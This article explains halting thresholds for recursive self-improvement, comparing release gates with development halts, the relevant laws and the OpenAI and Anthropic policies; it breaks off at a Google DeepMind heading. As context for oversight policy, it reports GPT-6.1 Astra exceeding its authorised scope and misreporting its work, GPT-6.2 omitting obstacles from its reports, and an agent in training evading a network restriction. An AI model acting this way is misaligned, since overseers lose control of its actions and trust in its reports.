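# Thresholds for halting recursive self-improvement, and monitoring AI development inside the training pipeline

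## What recursive self-improvement and a halting threshold are

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. A halting threshold is a condition that a developer sets in advance and that, if met, obliges it to stop specified development work. I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far surpassing people in all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. When to stop became a practical question in 2026, as Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) and OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) published figures on how much of their own research AI systems now do. The easiest way to see what a threshold would have to cover is to follow one model from its data to its customers.

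### One model, from data to release

The training pipeline is the sequence of data preparation, pretraining, reinforcement learning, testing and research experiments that produces a model. AI systems now do some of the work at every stage. Most of the figures come from the developers, and outsiders can check few of them.

The sequence begins with data. Staff gather and filter text and code, and have existing models write some of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this synthetic data as increasingly important to AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, calls it plausible that today's models already create or select better training data for the next generation.

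In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text from a very large dataset, in a run that uses many chips. At this stage, AI systems mostly write and repair software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to a debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. With each release, the company also asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against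 treating these figures as speedups of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. A program can mark many of these tasks, especially in code and mathematics, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits training on such tasks with a number of the past year's gains. A model can also train on data it has generated itself. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists training loops of this kind and separates them from systems that conduct AI research, because the two carry very different risks.

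Staff then test the model, and often test checkpoints (saved states) before training ends. AI systems chart the results and look for patterns across runs. At Anthropic, Claude also reviews proposed code changes before they merge. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Developers often use a new model on their own projects before any customer sees it. This is called internal deployment, and it turns the pipeline into a loop because the new model can write code and run experiments for its successor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both used inside their developers before public deployment. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays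 for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps. Not all of an agent's running time may be useful work, however, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

Release to people outside the developer comes last. A check at this stage is a release gate, which determines who may use the finished model, while a halting threshold determines whether work on the next model continues.

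People still make the high-level decisions in AI research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. OpenAI likewise reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents produce, and that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

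### The weak sense and the strong sense

Whether any of this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and companies use different ones. According to the Associated Press article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, published in the Los Angeles Times, some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, where AI systems help build better ones that contribute more to the next. Others reserve it for AI that pursues this goal fully autonomously.

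"Recursive" means that a process takes its own output as its next input. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, compares this to a family. Someone asks an AI for a better AI, its child, then asks the child for a child of its own. The loop can form without any single program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats it as a property of the whole research system. The improvements from one cycle have to add to the capacity for further improvement, so a growing share of the work being done by AI does not by itself prove that the loop exists.

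Anthropic has used both senses. In its June essay, it reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor "fully autonomously", and says "we are not there yet". In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", meaning that progress was now speeding up mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. Claude took on more of the research between June and September, but the two statements differ mainly because Amodei used the term more broadly. OpenAI writes of "progress toward RSI" and of "aligned, full RSI" without defining either. It says it has reached one of its milestones, a "research intern" that works under human direction. The other is an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions with less supervision.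 Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's models is built by the one before it, though still with human involvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

The choice between these senses determines when a halting threshold would take effect. If a developer had promised to stop on reaching recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, it would have had to stop years ago, and nobody would take the promise seriously. A promise that used the strong sense might never take effect, even if development became many times faster. Anthropic thinks the most likely course is that AI does most of the work, people keep setting the direction, and the gains still compound, all of which such a promise would permit. It would take effect only after people had stopped directing the work, and so probably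 when they understood it least.

A usable threshold therefore has to fall between the two senses and be set on something that comes in degrees. Epoch AI, a research institute, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, using this scale, found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The person need not understand the result in any depth, which matters to the arguments for stopping.

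### Why anyone would stop

One worry about recursive self-improvement is its speed. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that development gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He called the likely result "extremely scary". Testing, security and human understanding would all have to keep up. OpenAI says that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Chan and colleagues fear that faster research could produce the means of attack before the means of defence. They also suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure.

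They also describe the worry about understanding as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automation can increase the need for oversight, because agents produce more code and experiments to review, and each decision matters more if the next model brings a bigger jump in capability. It can also reduce the oversight provided, because researchers who no longer do the work by hand lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors. But automation could narrow the gap too, since AI systems leave extensive logs and free up human time for checking. There is little evidence so far on which effect is larger. One piece of testimony comes from Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues. He writes that people are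 becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of research that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code any more.

Anthropic's worst case is that the rare misbehaviour of today's models compounds as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Salvaggio objects that the gains are in tasks a program can grade and that agents have failed at open-ended research. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not believe Anthropic's call for the option of a slowdown was genuine.

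### Promising in advance

People who disagree this much can still agree on a conditional commitment, a promise that "if this is observed, then we do that". Holden Karnofsky set out the reasoning in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). People who expect a dangerous capability soon expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or not at all think the commitment will require little beyond some testing. Both groups can accept it only if the condition identifies the danger fairly well, because a threshold triggered by harmless automation would impose safeguards that the sceptics expected to avoid.

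In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a tripwire capability, the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy a model with this capability only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can meet neither condition should not deploy or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

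Evaluators can't test the tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices build the weapon, so they use easier tasks. A model that fails an easy task is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes isn't necessarily close. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

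The form also applies to recursive self-improvement, with an awkward change in what has to be assessed. Karnofsky's tripwire applies to a model, which evaluators can test. Recursive self-improvement is a process that involves an organisation's staff, agents, computers and review practices, so much of the evidence has to come from observing the organisation at work.

That evidence can come from leading or lagging indicators. A leading indicator changes before the harmful condition arrives, while a lagging indicator shows the condition only after it has begun. Chan and colleagues class scores on AI research tasks as leading, because a model can score well on them before anyone hands research over to it. Their count of defects in AI-written work lags, because someone has to find the defects first. Bodkin and colleagues, however, call several of these measures lagging, including the scores on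 research tasks.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an indicator leads or lags only relative to some condition. Test scores rise before AI takes over research, but after any acceleration that went into training the model that earned them. Whoever writes the threshold therefore has to name the condition first. Early warning is also less certain. Chan and colleagues caution that benchmarks leave out the ambiguity and long feedback loops of real research, so a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how far off it is.

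### What a threshold must specify

Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The trigger needs a quantity to measure, a number that sets the threshold and a rule for what counts as evidence. The pause also needs a scope, which makes six elements in all. Some researchers distrust such precision. One of 25 AI researchers in a survey cited by Bodkin and colleagues remarked that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it. This is a real drawback, but a vague red line lets the developer decide afterwards what it promised.

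Bodkin and colleagues propose a small halt that has all six elements. In a comprehension audit, an examiner questions researchers about work they are responsible for, and the researchers may not use AI during the session. The halt covers one piece of work at a time and would not by itself stop recursive self-improvement, but it illustrates what each element does.

1. The quantity measured. This has to be something observable that stands in for the process, such as the speed of capability progress or the share of research that AI leads. In the audit it is how well the responsible people collectively understand the work.
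2. The number, meaning the value at which the obligation begins. The audit has a minimum grade. For the figures on automation that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company had proposed a value that would trigger limits.
3. The evidence and the decision rule: which records count, how sure the judge must be, and what follows when an estimate is a range with the number somewhere inside it. The auditors review the work beforehand and then hold something like a thesis defence.
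4. Who decides whether the condition has come true. A developer that judges its own case has a commercial reason to find that it has not. The audit gives the decision to independent examiners and allows an appeal.
5. What stops. A halt might cover a single training run, all work on the most capable models, or the use of agents in research. A failed audit stops development of the affected work and any release that depends on it, and repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release.
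6. The restart condition, which is what the developer must show before halted work may resume. After a failed audit, the contributors have to put the failure right and the examiners have to verify that they have done so.

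## How a halt on development differs from a gate on release

A check before release can have all six of these elements and still not restrict recursive self-improvement, because the loop depends on how the developer uses the model internally. Such a check is easy to confuse with a halt on development because developers tend to put both in one policy and base them on the same tests. In their pure forms, they differ on five points.

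| | Release gate | Halt on development |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plan to offer a model to outsiders | A measured condition, whether or not anyone plans a release |
| Thing judged | One model and the safeguards around it | The developer's whole research process |
| Main harm | Misuse by customers, or misbehaviour in their hands | Loss of oversight inside the developer |
| Timing | Near the end of the pipeline, once per model | Any time, including the middle of a training run |
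| What a "no" stops | Outside use of that model | The specified training, experiments or use of agents |

The difference in trigger matters most. If a company keeps its best model internal for six months, a release gate has no effect during that time. Someone needs to check a halting threshold on a schedule or continuously, because acceleration can begin without a release.

A release gate evaluates a fixed model, so testers can repeat the same tests, but a halt on development requires evaluating a research process that changes while it is being measured. Two developers could have identical models, with one using them as coding assistants and the other letting thousands of agents run experiments with little review. Testing the models would produce the same results for both developers, even though only the second is close to losing oversight.

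Harms during development and harms after release call for different safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and monitors them closely. At external deployment, it adds protection against misuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of what could go wrong before external deployment. A model doing research could alter evaluation results, generate unsuitable training data or give staff misleading accounts of experiments. Such work may look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if it survives review it could compromise the safety measures for later models. A filter on customer requests would not help, because no customer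 is involved.

A release gate comes early enough for misuse by customers, since they can't misuse a model before they have access to it. It may come too late for self-improvement, because a model can start contributing to its successor on the first day that staff have access to it. But a halt can't replace a release gate, because a developer that stops training can still sell the models it already has.

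### What continues after a refused release

Suppose a developer finishes a model, tests it and decides not to release it. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are still on the company's servers. Staff can still use it to write code, produce data and run experiments for its successor. They can also keep training the unreleased model, which produces a new model that starts with the old one's abilities. If the successor passes the release gate, outsiders see only one new model, though the developer has built two. Withholding the first model may also leave more chips for research, because none are needed to serve it to customers.

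A model that is unfit for customers is also not necessarily safer inside the company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November document, staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this point. A model that tends to exceed its instructions could do more damage with that access than in a customer's chat window.

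GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case so far of a gate on release. OpenAI designed it for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, to handle complex tasks with little human intervention, and aimed to release it in October 2026. In late September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited The New York Times in attributing the decision to the model's failure to meet safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even where that could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks instead of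 stopping short, and Jain said it was hard to balance the two.

Jain described the standard as one for models that OpenAI ships to users, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It was a release gate, and it stopped the release, but OpenAI did not discard the model. Digital Trends reports that the company planned to find the cause of the regression while it kept refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI can use the model's base for further training, which may produce new models. Both accounts describe what OpenAI planned or could do, and neither documents a particular training run. They agree that the decision blocked one version of a product without ending work on the underlying model.

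Less than two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not establish whether the new model grew out of the shelved one. By OpenAI's assessment, the new model is the first it has deployed externally that meets its High level for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier. The new model also showed some of the old problem. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

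None of these reports establishes whether OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.1 for their own research in the meantime, but the decision not to release it did not forbid that. A separate decision did interrupt the pipeline that autumn. Training and evaluation of the most capable models stopped for 11 days after an agent in training got around a network restriction.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Both controls appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability levels for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical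 if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

A system's capability level determines when it must have safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that came with the policy, states that before deployment, a system at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A system at Critical must also have them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it.

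In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may continue developing such a model under suitable security controls, but it must have protection against misuse in place before outsiders get access. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same requirement applies at Critical in the other two areas, including self-improvement.

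Some provisions of OpenAI's framework apply before release, so the division between a halt on development and a gate on release is not always clear. The framework counts some purely internal uses as deployments, namely those of significant agents that represent a substantial increase in capability. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will also assess a checkpoint during development. For models that reach the High threshold in cybersecurity, the framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment, which a pure release gate would not do.

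For self-improvement at High, however, OpenAI lists only security controls as a specific safeguard. It sets no matching requirement for large-scale internal use, even though that is where a model good at AI research would have its effect. A separate provision on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI treats as a research topic and not yet as a tracked area, does propose a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also objected that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

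OpenAI had to apply the stricter level in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capability. It already monitored training and evaluations that gave strong models access to tools, and it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also required its strictest security for work involving the model, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to better-protected systems. A release gate could not have imposed these conditions, because they applied to OpenAI's own use of the model.

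OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, is dated 3 September. Reaching Critical did not rule out training or release, because the framework allows both if OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, its leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight.

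OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rule that says "halt until we have specified the safeguards" gives a developer a strong reason to specify them early, but it is less useful if the developer is still drafting them while deciding whether the rule applies.

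Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed a common standard in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. Because the duty would depend on capability, it could apply to a company with no plans to release a model. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

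### What the law requires for release and for internal use

Existing law attaches most of its duties to release. The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes its obligations for general-purpose models on companies that place such models on the European market by making them available there for the first time. It excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to an explanatory recital at the front of the Act, the obligations also should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

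That wording leaves it unclear whether the Act covers an unreleased model that writes much of the code and data for a model the company then sells. A regulator could argue that the unreleased model was essential to the product, and the company could answer that it was doing research, which the Act excludes.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must evaluate them, report serious incidents, secure them against attack and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from development. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criterion or of learning that it will, so notice can be due before training ends. These duties can therefore apply during development, but they cover models intended for the market.

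The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, at trigger points that may include training compute levels or development stages. They must always consider four risks, including loss of control, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a capability that can create risk. Their report to the European Commission on each model must describe, among other things, how the model is used to develop other models.

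The code also contains a provision close to a halt. Signatories commit to proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they must first take measures that make the risks acceptable. But each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and companies that haven't signed the code have made no such commitment.

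Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The last three measures limit a model's availability on the market. A request to reduce risk might in principle affect how a company develops a model, but the Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more explicitly. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and developers must publish a report on a new model by that point. However, large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model "or use it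 extensively internally", and it must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Two things limit how much this helps with self-improvement. First, the law defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A research programme that doubles its speed does not meet that definition, however much harder it becomes to supervise. Second, the remedy is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general must seek in court, and no official can order training to stop.

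SB 53 does, however, require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer committed in its framework to halt development at a stated threshold, training past that threshold could break the law. The developer could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely, including any training in progress. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

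New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 included a release gate: it would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced that ban with duties modelled on California's, including a duty to publish a framework that covers internal use. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. This law, too, contains no power to halt a training run. For now, a halt on training therefore depends on a developer's promise, and these laws can at most enforce parts of that promise.

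### Whether a strict gate would remove the reason to train

One argument against a separate halt is that a strict enough release gate would also stop development. Developers rely on revenue from customers to cover the high cost of training a frontier model, so a developer that expected to be refused release would not train the model.

A simple calculation shows when a release gate deters training. Let *C* be the cost of training a model, *R* the revenue from releasing it, *p* the chance that it passes the gate, and *V* its value to the developer's own work. Training pays if *pR* + *V* is greater than *C*. Suppose, using invented figures, that training costs $2 billion, release would bring in $5 billion, and the internal value is $0.5 billion. If the chance of passing is 90%, the expected return is $5 billion and the developer trains the model. If a stricter gate cuts that chance to 20%, the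 expected return falls to $1.5 billion, so the gate prevents the training as well as the release. But if the internal value rises to $2.5 billion, the developer will train even a model that is certain to fail. The gate therefore deters training less as models become more useful for AI research, which is also when a halt would matter most.

The value of using a model internally is hard to estimate. OpenAI's heavy use of agents in its own research suggests that this value is no longer small, but the agents' running time has no obvious price. The value also depends on the release gate, because much of it comes from getting the next product to market sooner. If no later model could ever pass the gate, faster research would give a developer little more to sell. A permanent ban on releasing anything more capable, applied to every developer, might therefore stop most commercial training. Even then,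 a company could use its models to design drugs or write ordinary software and sell the results, and a government might pay for models that the public would never use.

Unlike a permanent ban, a real release gate blocks one version and leaves the developer free to submit another, which is a reason to do more training. OpenAI responded this way when GPT-6.1 was refused, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2, according to Bloomberg. One brief delay at a very rich company is weak evidence about the effects of a longer or stricter gate, but it gives no sign that investors stop funding training because a release was refused.

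Competition also weakens the objection. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A developer whose own gate has just blocked a release is under the same pressure, and its quickest way to catch up may be to use the unreleased model to develop the next one.

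## What the developers' published thresholds require

No law yet provides for a halt, so the wording of developers' own policies determines when one would happen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Only OpenAI's threshold requires the company to stop development, and it is unclear when that requirement takes effect and how much work it covers.

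### OpenAI: a research assistant, then a fivefold speedup

Despite the rewrite announced in August 2026, OpenAI still appears to use version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) used that version to explain what Critical means. In November, OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 against the same two levels. By then it had applied version 2 to Critical models for more than two months.

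Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was the first to give self-improvement its own category. Self-improvement had previously been part of "Model Autonomy", along with a model's ability to act alone for long periods and to copy itself. OpenAI separated it because it saw a distinct risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", which might be impossible to remedy.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' baseline in 2024. The criterion is the effect on researchers, so a model could qualify without resembling an engineer. For example, a model that was superb at debugging but poor at design would qualify if the overall gain were large enough. Fixing the baseline in 2024 keeps the threshold from rising as researchers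 get used to better tools.

OpenAI requires stronger security at this level, but otherwise treats it mainly as a warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. It writes that by then it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level would require.

OpenAI applied the definition when it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests that thezvi lists include diagnosing failed experiments, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. None of them measures how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers, so OpenAI has to judge whether the scores amount to the High level. In thezvi's view, the tests are good enough if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally.

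Critical applies to a model "capable of recursively self improving", which the framework equates with fully automated AI research and development. It then gives two indicators, either of which is enough:

- The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The framework gives no test for this.
- The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

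The lagging indicator doesn't require full automation, which is the strong sense of recursive self-improvement. If OpenAI's models sped up progress fivefold while people still chose every research question, the company would meet the definition. This makes the threshold more useful than the phrase "fully automated" suggests.

The threshold is hard to measure. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, "sped up to just 4 weeks". That implies an original interval of 20 weeks, but the public dates allow others. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, 14 weeks later, but didn't release o3 until April 2025, 31 weeks after the preview. One fifth of these intervals is about three weeks or about six, so a company that produced a new generation every five weeks would have crossed the threshold only if the interval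 is measured to o3's release. The model must also be "causing" the improvement. A generation that arrived early because OpenAI had bought more chips presumably wouldn't count, but the framework has no method for separating the model's contribution from that of the extra chips.

OpenAI's procedure also doesn't suit an indicator of this kind. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores, and may add "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. This can work for an ability that a model has on the day of the test, but the lagging indicator describes several months of the company's history, which no step in the procedure measures. OpenAI's November assessment did include a capability index, which could in principle track the pace of progress,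 but thezvi found too few data points to tell whether the new models were above the trend.

### What OpenAI's duty to halt covers

OpenAI must halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires adequate safeguards during development, so a written plan alone would not satisfy it. But OpenAI has not defined the Critical standard, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out when version 2 appeared.

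The framework also doesn't specify whether "further development" means work on the model that crossed the threshold, on its successors or on every frontier model. If one model has a dangerous skill, stopping work on that model might be enough. But a fivefold speedup could come from several models working together, and halting one of them might leave most of the speedup in place.

Another provision could weaken the duty. If a rival develops or releases a system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's conduct and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The provision does not expressly lift the halt, but it could shorten one by lowering the standard of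 safeguards that OpenAI must specify before resuming.

OpenAI published a second relevant document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 and designates it as its framework under California's SB 53. It places self-improvement under loss of control, which it divides into three tiers. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. There is no criterion for the speed of progress. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high. It may approve continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable, which implies some limit on development but does not require a halt.

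SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish under it. OpenAI's explicit duty to halt is instead in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California therefore probably couldn't fine OpenAI merely for ignoring that duty.

### Anthropic: from twice the old rate to twice the fastest rate

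Anthropic has rewritten its threshold more often. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, split the threshold for AI research into two levels, according to the policy's revision history (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the "rate of effective scaling".

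Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. In the policy at that time, Anthropic used effective compute as the unit and roughly estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year for the leading models from 2018 to 2024. Two years of progress at that rate in one year would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

Anthropic first had trouble with the lower level. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to present an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks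 later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The new version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, effective 2 April, specified that it meant the rate at which aggregate capabilities advance.

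Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the two readings can give very different results. Suppose half of progress comes from researchers' work and half from growth in computing power. Doubling the researchers' productivity would then raise the rate of progress by only 50%. The company would have crossed the threshold under the productivity reading but would be only halfway to it under the capabilities reading.

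The version effective in July 2026 also changed the baseline. It sets the threshold at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate of progress, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI. If progress on some index averaged 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, and later ran at 15 points a year for a sustained period, the old threshold would be 20 points a year and the new one 30. This makes the threshold harder to reach whenever the fastest earlier rate exceeds the old average. But because attribution to AI only has to be plausible, the threshold is easier to apply when evidence of the cause is incomplete than it would be if proof were required.

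Crossing the threshold can change what Anthropic has to assess and justify, but it does not oblige the company to stop. Version 3.0 withdrew Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause unilaterally. It relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across the company's deployed models. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, "even if not required by the RSP".

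Version 3.2, from April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects members of Anthropic's board, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. It could use these powers to expose a poor argument for continuing, but they do not let it order a halt.

### Google DeepMind: a safety case before internal use

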